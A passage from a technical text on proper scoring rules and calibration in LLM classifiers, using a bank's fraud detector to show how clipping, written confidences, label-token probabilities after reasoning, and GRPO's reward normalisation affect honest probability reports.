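|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (0.70 or 0.10) | −0.240 | +0.090 | 0 | −0.150 |
| Overconfident (0.99 or 0.01) | −0.240 | +0.090 | −0.046 | −0.196 |
| Constant (always 0.40) | −0.240 | 0 | 0 | −0.240 |

The constant classifier always reports the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery give a weather example, a forecast for Seattle on Independence Day that repeats the historical record for 4 July. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack *sharpness*, the concentration of the forecasts. Sharpness depends only on the reports, so the overconfident classifier is sharper than the informed one without being more informative.

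A bank might want to reward the classifier only for beating the base-rate forecaster. Subtracting the base-rate forecaster's score doesn't change the best report, because that score depends only on the outcome. Dividing by it as well gives a *skill score*, a standard measure in weather forecasting, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The constant report of 0.4 scores −0.36 on a fraud and −0.16 on a genuine message. If the bank computes a skill score for each message separately, dividing by those amounts makes errors on genuine messages count more than twice as much, and the best report at p = 0.7 falls to about 0.51. The distortion fades when the bank computes a single skill score over many messages.

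### How little a near-optimal score guarantees

A strictly proper score is highest on average when the report equals the true probability, but the Brier score is very flat around that maximum. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores −0.21 on average and reporting 0.8 scores −0.22. That error of 0.1 lowers the average score by only 0.01, though it could easily matter to a bank that uses a threshold to make decisions.

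Such a small difference is also hard to detect in the data. A report of 0.8 scores 0.05 more than 0.7 on a fraudulent message and 0.15 less on a genuine one. The average loss of 0.01 is small compared with that variation, so the bank would need roughly 340 such messages before the loss amounted to two standard errors.

Band and colleagues note that proper scoring rules don't guarantee that weaker notions of calibration hold near their optimum. The strongest notion they define, *distribution calibration*, requires that among all cases given the same full list of probabilities, the label frequencies match the whole list. *Classwise calibration* requires a match for each label separately. *Confidence calibration* requires only that the top label's probability match how often that label is right. Suppose a classifier gives 0.7 to "fraud" for half the messages and is right on 80% of them, and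 gives 0.7 to "genuine" for the other half and is right on 60%. It is confidence calibrated, because 70% of its top labels are right, but it is not classwise calibrated, because 80% of the messages given a 0.7 probability of fraud are fraud.

At the exact optimum every report equals the true probability, so all three notions hold. Just short of it, none of them has to hold exactly, but there is a limit to how badly they can fail. If the average Brier score is within ε of what honest reports would score, ECE can't exceed √ε, because an average gap is never larger than the root-mean-square gap. A seemingly negligible shortfall of 0.01 therefore still allows an ECE of up to 0.1, which is substantial. The bank also can't observe the shortfall, because it doesn't know the true probabilities. A mean score of −0.196 might come from honest reports on difficult messages or from overconfident reports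 on easier ones.

One classifier can have a better score than another but worse calibration. The overconfident classifier, for example, has a better Brier score than the constant one but a worse ECE.

### When optimising a proper score does give calibration

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note that real training searches a limited family of models, and even the member with the lowest loss can be miscalibrated. Their example has one input number x and two equally common classes. In the first class x is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and in the second from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 when x is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it can't match these steps and ends up badly miscalibrated. The same family contains a perfectly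 calibrated model that always reports one half, but the S-shaped curve has a lower loss because it is more informative.

The condition they identify is about *post-processing*, which means replacing each report by some function of that report. A classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing improves its expected score. If 70% of the messages that get a report of 0.9 are frauds, changing every 0.9 to 0.7 raises the score on those messages by an average of 0.04. If 90% of them are frauds, strict propriety implies that no replacement for 0.9 can improve the expected score.

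A trained network can't be expected to be perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only gradual post-processing, where the correction changes no faster than the report does, and call the largest possible improvement in Brier score the post-processing gap. They compare this gap with the *smooth calibration error*, the largest average product of the prediction error y − q and a gradual function of q that stays between −1 and 1. The gap is at least the square of this error and at most twice the error. The overconfident classifier has a gap of 0.046, the gain from changing 0.99 to 0.70 and 0.01 to 0.10. Its smooth calibration error is 0.144, which bounds the gap between 0.021 and 0.288.

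This condition is much weaker than being close to the true probabilities. The base-rate forecaster satisfies it, because no function of 0.4 scores better on average than 0.4 itself. So meeting the condition shows that forecasts are calibrated, but not whether they are informative.

Błasiok and colleagues think that large networks often meet the condition because a few extra layers can represent any simple correction, so if an easy gain remained, training would have stopped too early. This is a heuristic, which they prove only for idealised training procedures. The argument also requires that the correction bring no gain on *new* data. They suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers failed this requirement because those networks fitted small training sets exactly. *L_2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends the theory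 to training with a penalty on large parameters, and notes that smooth calibration error gives upper and lower bounds on the usual binned ECE.

The bank can test the condition without knowing any true probabilities by fitting a simple correction on one set of labelled messages and checking whether it improves the score on another set. Band and colleagues point out that recalibrating classifiers this way, by optimising a proper score such as the log score, tends to produce approximate confidence calibration in practice.

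### Rounding, clipping and floors

A written report usually takes one of a fixed set of values, such as the whole percentages. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the best report is then one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability. For the Brier score, it is the closer of the two. With whole percentages, this rounding changes the report by at most 0.005 and reduces the expected reward by at most 0.000025. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use whole numbers from 0 to 10, so the rounding error can reach 0.05 and the reduction can reach 0.0025. Both reductions are small enough to ignore in most uses.

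With the log score, the report closest to the true probability isn't always the best one when reports are limited to whole percentages. If p = 0.997, the closest report is 100%, but its expected score is minus infinity, and the best report is 99%. Infinite penalties are also unusable in training, so developers limit them, and how they do so affects whether the score stays proper.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues *clip* the confidence, treating anything below 0.001 as 0.001 and anything above 0.999 as 0.999. All reports from 0.999 to 1 then earn the same reward. The score is still proper, because an honest report is always among the best, but it is no longer strictly proper at the extremes. They argue that the effect is negligible because the limit is so small. That seems right on a continuous scale, but the effect is larger on their scale from 0 to 10. A report of 10 now counts as 0.999 and has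 a higher expected reward than a report of 9 whenever p is above about 0.978, whereas without clipping it would be the best report only if p were 1.

*AlphaBet* analyses a *floor*, which instead limits the penalty. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome or of 0.001, whichever is larger. This score isn't even proper. Suppose one in 2,000 messages of a certain harmless-looking kind is a fraud. Reporting a fraud probability of zero scores the same as reporting the honest 0.0005 when the message is a fraud, because the floor applies to both, and slightly higher when it is genuine.

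The distortion extends past the floor. Reporting zero gives a higher expected score than reporting the true probability whenever that probability is below about 0.0027. A bank using a classifier trained on this score could not distinguish a risk of one in 500 from a risk of one in a million, which could matter if the bank delivers millions of messages a day. The Brier score never falls below −1, so it needs no floor, and *AlphaBet* uses it for the main experiments.

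## How the classifier states its probability

A scoring rule takes a report q as input. The classifier can write q as a number, or the bank can read q from the probability that the model assigns to the label it outputs. The third premise requires that the chosen form can express the true probability. The form also determines what is sampled during training and what the reward scores.

| Form of the report | What training samples | What the reward scores |
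|---|---|---|
| One written number | The reasoning, the label and the digits | The number |
| A written distribution | The reasoning and a number for every label | One of the numbers, or the whole list |
| Several answers with confidences | The reasoning, the answers and a number for each | Each number, against whether its answer is right |
| The probability of the label token | The reasoning, if there is any, and sometimes the label | The probability the model gives to a label |

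### A written confidence number

Any language model can write its probability as a number, and a bank can read that number even if it has only a text interface to the model. However, models use very few different numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different confidence values on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. It wrote exactly 95% more than half the time. The pattern was the same on four datasets and with two models.

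If 60% of the bank's messages carry a confidence of 0.95, the bank can't use confidence to choose which of them to check when its staff have time for only some. Ties also complicate evaluation. Merdjanovska and colleagues examined a measure based on the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining cases as the evaluator discards the least confident ones. Where many cases tie, the curve has a gap, and the evaluator has to choose how to fill it. Consistency sampling, which takes confidence from the agreement between repeated answers, ranked best under one choice and worst under the other.

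Reinforcement learning doesn't easily widen the range of values the classifier writes. A policy-gradient update uses only sampled rollouts, so a value that the classifier never writes is never rewarded. Suppose the honest report for one message is 0.7, but the classifier writes 0.95 in 90% of its rollouts and 0.7 in one of every 10,000. In 43% of groups of eight rollouts, all eight contain 0.95. If their labels also agree, they receive the same reward, and the group has no effect on the number. A report of 0.7 appears in about one group in 1,250. When 0.95 receives a lower reward than some other value, the update makes 0.95 less likely, but most of the probability it loses goes to values that were already common, such as 0.9, and hardly any goes to 0.7. The classifier may still learn to write 0.7 for this message, because all messages share the same parameters and it may learn to write 0.7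 on others first.

One remedy, from Merdjanovska and colleagues, works without changing the model. It averages the digits the model could write, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model would write 0.95 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, the weighted report is 0.77, a value the model might never write. This method gave the best result on the accuracy-rejection measure, 2.3 points above the plain written number, without extra compute at inference.

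Another remedy is to train without sampling the number. *ConfTuner* fine-tunes models on what it calls a tokenized Brier score and proves that this is a proper scoring rule. A natural way to build such a loss is to multiply the Brier score of each allowed value by the probability that the model would write that value, then add up the results. The sum is the exact average score, which sampling only estimates. Every value then contributes to every update, although the probability of a value that starts at one in 10,000 still changes slowly.

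Training on the average Brier score gradually makes the weighting less useful. When the classifier draws its report at random, its expected loss is the squared distance between the average report and p, plus the variance of the reports, plus the unavoidable p(1 − p). For a classifier that alternates between 0.95 and 0.5 as above, the variance alone adds 0.049. The expected loss is lowest when the classifier writes a single value every time, which leaves no spread across the digits to average.

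### A written distribution over the labels

The bank can instead ask the model for a probability for every label. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, argue that this makes a model consider the alternatives before it states its confidence. They compared three prompts on Qwen3-4B, which asked for one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a probability each, or a distribution over all the answers. They then trained the model with each prompt, using a reward that adds a Brier score for the model's confidence to a score for correctness. The table gives ECE before and after training on three sets of multiple-choice exam questions.

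| Form of the report | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.224 → 0.091 | 0.243 → 0.174 | 0.808 → 0.688 |
| Two guesses | 0.181 → 0.046 | 0.230 → 0.155 | 0.768 → 0.581 |
| Full distribution | 0.044 → 0.038 | 0.091 → 0.052 | 0.472 → 0.451 |

On all three sets, the untrained model reporting the full distribution was better calibrated than the trained model reporting a single confidence, so the form of the report mattered more here than the training. A longer prompt with more detailed instructions didn't produce the same gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has difficulty finding the better way of reasoning through reinforcement learning alone if it isn't prompted to use it. None of the forms was adequate on MedXpertQA, a very hard medical exam on which the model got about 20% right.

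A single confidence is sometimes better than a distribution. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, gets 88% of MedQA right, and its ECE on that benchmark was 0.029 with a single confidence and 0.096 with a distribution. On olympiad mathematics, where a model usually works toward one answer, asking for a distribution lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67%, though training recovered the loss. A fraud classifier has a short fixed list of labels, so the mathematics result probably matters less to the bank.

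The reward in these experiments scores only the confidence in the chosen answer. The other entries in the list must bring the total to 1, because a malformed output earns −1, but their accuracy doesn't affect the reward. In the earlier example with three labels, the reports (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) would earn the same reward whatever the message's true label. A bank that needs the probability of a genuine request should base the reward on the Brier score for the full list.

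*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does score the full list. The target is the distribution of labels that human annotators gave to the same text. The reward is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the annotators', and this distance is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged how one sentence in each pair bears on the other, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average distance of 0.375 before training. Training with this reward lowered it to 0.192, while training toward the majority label raised it to 0.477, even though accuracy improved.

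This reward works because the target is a whole distribution, and it would fail with a single label per message. If the true probability of fraud is 0.7, the average distance from a single label is 0.50 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so the reward favours the overconfident report. A developer with only one label per message therefore needs a proper score, although almost any distance between distributions can be used with 100 labels per message.

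Wu and colleagues also multiplied the reward by a measure of annotator disagreement, so that contested sentences counted for more, and the distance fell a little further, to 0.181. The reason for this improvement is unclear, because their training algorithm, GRPO, divides the rewards for each text by their spread, which nearly cancels any factor applied equally to all of them.

### Several answers with separate confidences

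A bank with 200 departments might not want a probability for each of them, so the classifier can instead name a few candidates and give a confidence for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trained Qwen3-8B to name three, with a reward that counts the correct answers and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences. For any given set of answers, the expected reward is highest when each confidence equals the probability that its answer is right. If only one answer can be right, the honest confidences add up to at most 1, and the remainder is the probability that none of the three is right. If several can be right, the total may exceed 1.

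This training gave an ECE of 0.01 for the top answer on DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions that allow more than one diagnosis. A model that also gave three answers but was trained without the calibration term had an ECE of 0.16. The training did badly on HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary paragraphs removed, where ECE for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer with one confidence.

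The paper traces this to a strong habit of giving confidences that add up to 1. The right answer was among the three for fewer than 30% of the questions, so an honest total would usually have been far below 1. The format rules allowed such totals, and the Brier term would have rewarded them. Exploration during training could have broken the habit, but it didn't. This looks like the same problem as the unwritten 0.7, except that the rare behaviour here involves three numbers.

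### The probability of the label token

A language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The bank can use the probability of the token "fraud" as the report instead of having the model write a number, which puts the report on a continuous scale. *SanSi* does this by listing the options under the letters A, B and so on, ending the prompt with "Answer:", and reading the model's raw scores for only those letters.

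The raw scores, or *logits*, can be any real numbers. A *link function* turns them into probabilities. With two labels, the usual link is the sigmoid,

q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the logit for fraud minus the logit for genuine. With more labels the usual link is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Reid and Williamson (2010) studied losses built by joining a proper score to a link, known as *proper composite losses*. The sigmoid matches each z to exactly one probability between 0 and 1, so it doesn't change which probability is best. It only relocates the optimum, to z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.85 for p = 0.7.

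The link affects how fast training approaches the optimum. With a sigmoid, the average slope in z is p − q for the log score and 2(p − q)q(1 − q) for the Brier score. The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero when the classifier is almost certain. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.99, the slopes are −0.29 for the log score and −0.0057 for the Brier score, so training with the Brier score corrects this overconfidence about 50 times more slowly. At q = 0.999 the ratio is about 500. This is a practical reason to prefer the log score when starting from a badly overconfident model, although both scores have the same optimum. *SanSi* minimises the sum of the two losses, which is also strictly proper.

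The softmax probabilities always sum to 1 over the options offered, even if none of them fits. *Narrow Decision Models*, whose running example is routing court communications to the units of a public legal office, handles this by including a "none of these" option. It also scores how well each option fits, independently of the others. For yes/no questions it uses a sigmoid.

Label probabilities also depend on the words and positions of the labels. *Narrow Decision Models* cites an independent test of Jev in which swapping the criteria attached to "yes" and "no" changed about half of the answers. No scoring rule can reveal this dependence if all the training prompts use one wording. The order of the options is easier to deal with. The paper's architecture gives sibling options the same position and prevents them from attending to each other, so each option keeps its probability when the options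 are reordered.

### Sampling a label and paying for its probability

Reinforcement learning can train a label probability even if the bank learns only whether the sampled label was right. Let the classifier sample label a from its own probabilities, and let q_a be the probability it gave to that label. Let c be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

r = c − q_a.

A right answer that the classifier thought unlikely earns a lot, and a wrong answer that it thought likely costs a lot. To find the average update, write y_a = 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, and treat q_a in the reward as a fixed number. The policy-gradient update, averaged over the labels the classifier might sample, is

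Σ q_a (y_a − q_a) ∇ log q_a = Σ (y_a − q_a) ∇q_a,

because q_a ∇ log q_a = ∇q_a. The Brier score for the full list is −Σ(q_a − y_a)², and its gradient is 2Σ(y_a − q_a) ∇q_a. The average update is therefore exactly half of the Brier gradient.

Suppose the classifier gives the parcel message a fraud probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7. Sampling "fraud" earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and sampling "genuine" earns an average of 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. Training therefore lowers the classifier's fraud probability in both cases. At 0.7, both averages are zero and training no longer moves the probability in either direction.

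The reward r is not a proper score. Its average over the sampled labels is highest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.02, and it is zero at the honest 0.7. The update still leads to 0.7 because it treats r as constant in q. If a developer also differentiated through the q_a inside the reward, training would settle at 0.6. Anyone monitoring the mean reward would see it fall as the classifier moved from 0.6 to 0.7.

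### Label probabilities after written reasoning

The derivation assumes that the label probability can take intermediate values, but after written reasoning it almost never does. Yaldiz and colleagues showed this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer 500 commonsense questions from CommonsenseQA and, separately, to label 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset as safe or unsafe. They also tested each model on a similar dataset it hadn't trained on, OpenBookQA for the questions and XSTest for the prompts.

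In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to output the label immediately, with the log score as the objective. In RLVR, they wrote their reasoning first, and the reward depended only on whether the label was right. The next table averages the results over the three model sizes and includes a modified version of RLVR that the paper proposes. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test set | Untrained | Supervised | RLVR | Modified RLVR |
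|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.23 | 76.3%, 0.07 | 79.8%, 0.19 | 78.4%, 0.13 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86.3%, 0.12 | 86.9%, 0.05 | 91.1%, 0.08 | 92.5%, 0.03 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.3%, 0.19 | 86.5%, 0.04 | 88.5%, 0.11 | 88.9%, 0.08 |
| XSTest (new) | 79.8%, 0.19 | 83.0%, 0.09 | 84.6%, 0.15 | 85.4%, 0.10 |

RLVR was about 3 points more accurate than supervised training on average, but its ECE was about twice as high. RLVR had a lower ECE than the untrained models because accuracy rose more than confidence did. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 98% to 99%, while accuracy rose from 80% to 86%. Yaldiz and colleagues also conclude that the models did not become less confident, since the distribution of confidences stayed close to 1.

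Reinforcement learning itself may not be the cause, since the two methods also differ in the score and in whether the model reasons first. In the first of two further experiments on the reasoning, the untrained models answered each training question 64 times. In between 95% and almost 100% of the rollouts, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave its final label a probability above 0.99, whether or not the label was right.

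In the other experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues took a question that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that ended in a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the label token only extracts the decision from the reasoning. Once the reasoning about the parcel message ends with "so this is a fraud", the next word is almost certain to be "fraud", even if the message is ambiguous. The model's uncertainty appears earlier, when it samples a line of reasoning. If the reasoning leads to "fraud" in 70% of rollouts and away from it in 30%, the label in each rollout can still have a probability of 0.99.

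These label tokens sometimes carry confidence information, although Yaldiz and colleagues say they carry none. Wang and colleagues also measured answer probabilities after reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, ECE was poor at 0.26, but AUROC was 0.74, so right answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Differences between probabilities very close to 1 can preserve a ranking even when they are too small to see in a histogram. On MedXpertQA, however, AUROC was 0.505, which is no better than chance.

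Yaldiz and colleagues argue that RLVR can't repair calibration because the untrained model produces almost no calibrated rollouts for training to reinforce. But a right-or-wrong reward wouldn't favour those rollouts even if they were common, because it gives no credit for a well-judged probability. The shortage matters more for a developer who adds a proper score and hopes that sampling will find rollouts with moderate label probabilities.

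### Training the label token directly

The modified RLVR leaves the reward for the reasoning unchanged but removes the label token from the policy-gradient update and trains it with a separate cross-entropy loss. If the sampled label is right, the target assigns it all the probability, and if it is wrong, the target spreads the probability equally over all the labels. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the equal spread so that the sampled label wouldn't become less probable than the others and contradict the reasoning.

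They present this as a way to lower confidence in wrong answers, and don't derive it from a scoring rule. With two labels, it nevertheless has the right optimum. Let p be the probability of fraud given the reasoning, and let the classifier sample "fraud" with probability q. The average target for "fraud" is

q(p + (1 − p)/2) + (1 − q)(p/2) = (p + q)/2,

which equals q only when q = p. The result depends on sampling the label. If training always took the label that the reasoning supports, the target for p = 0.7 would be 0.85. It also depends on having two labels. With three labels whose true probabilities are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the loss settles at about 0.59 for the first one, which is too low.

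In the experiments, the modification reduced ECE in every comparison with ordinary RLVR, from 0.13 to 0.09 on average. The largest drop was 8.4 percentage points (up to 9 in the paper's abstract), for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was about the same on average, with changes between −2.7 and +2.5 points. Supervised training still had the lower ECE in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The new loss had a weight of only 0.001 and there were only 500 training examples, so the label probabilities may not have got near their optimum.

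A more direct method is to reward the reasoning with the log-probability that the model then gives to the correct label. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compare rewards of this kind. Let h be the reasoning, x the prompt and y the correct label. The reward is log π(y | x, h), and its gradient is the average over sampled reasoning of

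log π(y | x, h) · ∇ log π(h | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, h).

The first term is a standard policy-gradient term, which makes reasoning more likely if it leads the model to give the right label a high probability. The second term is supervised training of the label given that reasoning, and it acts directly on the token whose probability Yaldiz and colleagues found stuck near 1. Training doesn't require sampling a label. Because the objective is the log score, it is strictly proper for the label's probability given the reasoning.

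This reward also discourages a classifier from expressing its doubt only through variation in its reasoning between rollouts. Suppose a message has a 70% chance of being a fraud, and 70% of rollouts end with a fraud probability of 0.99 and the other 30% with 0.01, regardless of whether the message is really a fraud. The average report is about 0.70, which is honest, but the bank sees only one rollout. A single rollout's log score averages −1.94, compared with −0.61 for always reporting 0.7.

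If the reward is the plain probability of the correct label instead of its logarithm, it no longer encourages honest probabilities. The classifier samples the correct label with that probability, so the average reward is the same as if a sampled label earned 1 when right and 0 when wrong. Using the probability directly reduces sampling noise, but the classifier still maximizes its expected reward by putting all its probability on the most likely label.

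Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models, mainly on mathematics. When a program could check the answers, the log-probability reward produced success rates as good as or better than those of the right-or-wrong reward. It also produced much lower perplexity, which means the model gave higher probability to the reference answers. The right-or-wrong and plain-probability rewards produced much higher perplexity than supervised training. Models that are confidently wrong have high perplexity, so this result fits what Yaldiz and colleagues saw, although perplexity doesn't measure calibration.

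As a side effect, the log-probability reward made the models shorten their reasoning early in training. The length later recovered on problems with short, checkable answers, but on those with long free-form answers the reasoning stayed very short, and training became much like supervised training without reasoning. A fraud label is short and checkable, so the first result is more relevant to the bank, though none of these experiments trained a fraud classifier.

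### When supervised training is enough

When the labels are known and the classifier writes no reasoning, the bank can instead use supervised training, which *Narrow Decision Models* claims reaches the same optimum with less noise. This is because, with the reward c − q_a, the reinforcement update averaged over the labels the classifier might have sampled is the supervised update for the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. Sampling one label gives only a noisy estimate of that average.

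The extra noise can be considerable. In the earlier example, a classifier reports 0.9 when p = 0.7. Suppose the two methods are scaled so that their average updates to z both equal −0.036. The supervised update has a standard deviation of 0.08 because some messages are frauds and some aren't. Sampling one label per message, without a baseline, raises the standard deviation to 0.15. This roughly triples the variance, so the bank would need about three times as many messages to estimate the direction equally well.

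Supervised training can also use distributions as labels. *SanSi* trains toward a single option when one is correct, toward the annotators' distribution when a crowd labelled the item, and toward equal probabilities when the text lacks the evidence to decide. In all three cases, a proper score is optimal when the classifier's probabilities match the target.

The usual reason to give up this simplicity is that reasoning makes the classifier more accurate. SanSi adds computation without adding text. It passes its internal state through the same 24 layers eight times and reads the label probabilities after each pass. The combined log and Brier loss is applied to the probabilities from every pass. Gradients flow through the whole computation, so training needs no sampling. On 10,027 test decisions, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, SanSi reached 72.0% accuracy, compared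 with 58.4% for a single-pass model of the same shape. On plain classification items, the gain was only 3.1 points.

A proper loss and exact gradients didn't guarantee good calibration. The following results are from the same three-seed comparison, for models trained on the same data with the same loss.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, one pass | 58.4% | 0.069 ± 0.020 |
| Ouro-1.4B, one pass | 58.6% | 0.137 ± 0.009 |
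| Qwen3.5-4B, one pass | 73.8% | 0.113 ± 0.003 |
| SanSi after three passes | 70.4% | 0.082 ± 0.010 |
| SanSi after eight passes | 72.0% | 0.093 ± 0.012 |

SmolLM2 and Ouro are almost equally accurate, but Ouro's calibration error is twice as large. More than half of the test items came from sources the models hadn't trained on, which probably accounts for some of the error. In SanSi, confidence kept rising after the answers had settled, and calibration stopped improving after the third pass. Extra computation can therefore produce overconfidence even when no text is involved.

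Reinforcement learning is still necessary when the bank learns only whether the department it chose was the right one. The bank can't compute the supervised loss from that outcome alone, but it can compute c − q_a. The estimate stays correct on average if the bank samples departments from the classifier's probabilities. If it always picks the most likely department, it never learns about the others.

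Written reasoning also requires sampling, but the bank can limit the sampling to the reasoning and train the final probability exactly. The log-probability reward does this for a label token, and a tokenized Brier score could do the same for a written number. Sampling the number as well adds noise, and a classifier that already writes 95% for most messages would have little chance to learn to write anything else.

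## What the training update optimises

A strictly proper reward is highest on average when the classifier reports the true probability, but the training algorithm has to estimate that average from a few rollouts. The fourth premise is that the algorithm's updates, taken together, follow the expected reward. Standard GRPO violates this premise, so a classifier trained with a strictly proper reward can end up reporting a 0.99 probability of fraud for messages of which 70% are fraudulent.

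### From rewards to advantages

Each rollout's gradient is multiplied by its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the rollout did than the policy does on average. In the first section, this factor was R − b. Suppose the classifier produces G rollouts for one message, with rewards r₁, …, r_G. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares four ways of computing the advantage.

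| Algorithm | Advantage of rollout i | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) | r_i minus a second model's prediction of the reward | Correct |
| RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) | r_i minus the mean of the other G − 1 rewards | Correct |
| GRPO without normalisation | r_i minus the mean of all G rewards | Correct, times 1 − 1/G |
| GRPO | r_i minus the mean of all G rewards, divided by their standard deviation plus ε | Biased |

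The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the rollout leaves the average update unchanged, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and raising the probability of some texts lowers that of others by the same total. In PPO this holds even if the second model predicts badly, although bad predictions add noise. GRPO's mean depends slightly on the rollout because it includes the rollout's own reward, but this only shrinks the average update. RLOO's advantages are exactly G/(G − 1) times those of GRPO without normalisation, so with four rollouts the two differ only by a factor of 4/3 in step size.

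Dividing by the standard deviation makes training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If every group had the same standard deviation, the division too would change only the size of the step. With a proper score, though, the standard deviation depends on whether the message was fraudulent.

### How the division moves the target

Suppose training has brought the classifier close to the honest report for the parcel message, and four rollouts give 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The reward is the Brier score. The table shows the advantages with and without the division, and their averages when p = 0.7.

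| Report | Undivided: fraud | Undivided: genuine | Undivided: average | Divided: fraud | Divided: genuine | Divided: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.055 | −0.145 | −0.005 | +1.29 | −1.46 | +0.46 |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.005 | −1.52 | +1.36 | −0.66 |

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the report with the highest average advantage from the honest 0.7 to 0.8, which leads by a wide margin. The four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.043 if the message is a fraud and 0.099 if it is genuine, so the advantages on genuine messages are divided by a number more than twice as large. Under the Brier score, 0.7 is the best report only because changing the report affects the reward more on a genuine message than on a fraud, which makes up for genuine messages being the minority here. The division removes most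 of that difference.

*AlphaBet* makes a related point about scale. Suppose the bank doubled every reward on genuine messages. The best report for the parcel message would fall from 0.7 to about 0.54, because genuine messages would count twice as much. But if ε is negligible, the doubling cancels when the advantages are divided, so the two rewards would produce identical updates even though their best reports differ.

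*AlphaBet* also derives where the divided update points. Every rollout in a group faces the same outcome k. If the group is large, its standard deviation is close to σ_k, the spread of the score across the classifier's reports when k happens. The outcome occurs with probability p(k), and the division scales its contribution by 1/(σ_k + ε). The average update is therefore the one that the same proper score would give if the true probabilities were proportional to

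p(k)/(σ_k + ε).

Because the score is strictly proper, the update moves the model towards these altered probabilities. They equal the true ones only if σ_k is the same for every outcome.

With two outcomes and reports bunched closely around some value q, an approximation gives a simple answer. In Savage's representation, the score for a fraud changes with q at the rate (1 − q)G″(q), where G″ is the curvature of the function G. The score for a genuine message changes at the rate −qG″(q). For closely bunched reports, the spread is roughly this rate times the spread of the reports themselves. The ratio of σ for fraud to σ for genuine is therefore about (1 − q) to q. The curvature cancels, so the result is the same for any smooth strictly proper score. If ε is negligible, the target's odds are

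p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

At p = q = 0.7, the target odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or a probability of about 0.845, so the update moves an honest classifier's reports away from 0.7. If the reports moved to 0.845 and clustered there, the next target would be about 0.93, and the one after that 0.97. The target keeps moving towards 1 for any p above one half, and towards 0 for any p below it. When p is exactly one half, the target matches the current reports, so nothing corrects a mistaken report.

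Under the same approximation, the division makes the two outcomes equally steep, so the average push on the report is proportional to p − (1 − p), or 0.4 for the parcel message, whatever q is. A reward equal to minus the absolute difference between report and outcome has exactly this average slope, so the division in effect replaces the Brier score with that improper reward. As an earlier section showed, the best report under it at p = 0.7 is 1.

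The result is exact for groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with only two rewards, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of their difference. If two rollouts report different probabilities, the higher report gets the higher reward whenever the message is a fraud. For the parcel message, this happens 70% of the time, whether the reports are 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.99 and 0.98.

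The distortion is small while the reports are widely scattered. For the group in the first section, with reports of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the two standard deviations are 0.245 and 0.276, so the target would be only 0.72. Bereket and Leskovec examined three policies at p = 0.7 with the log score: one spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, one concentrated around 0.7, and one concentrated near 1. For these policies, the formula gives targets of 0.70, about 0.82 and about 0.99. An algorithm can therefore appear sound early in training but distort the probabilities later, as the classifier's reports become more consistent.

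A larger ε would help, but it would have to be so large that the division would hardly normalise anything. If the reports have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.7, ε would have to be about 0.8 to bring the target down to 0.71, while the standard deviations of the rewards are only 0.03 and 0.07. *AlphaBet* used an ε of 0.000001 when it tested the division.

### More than two labels

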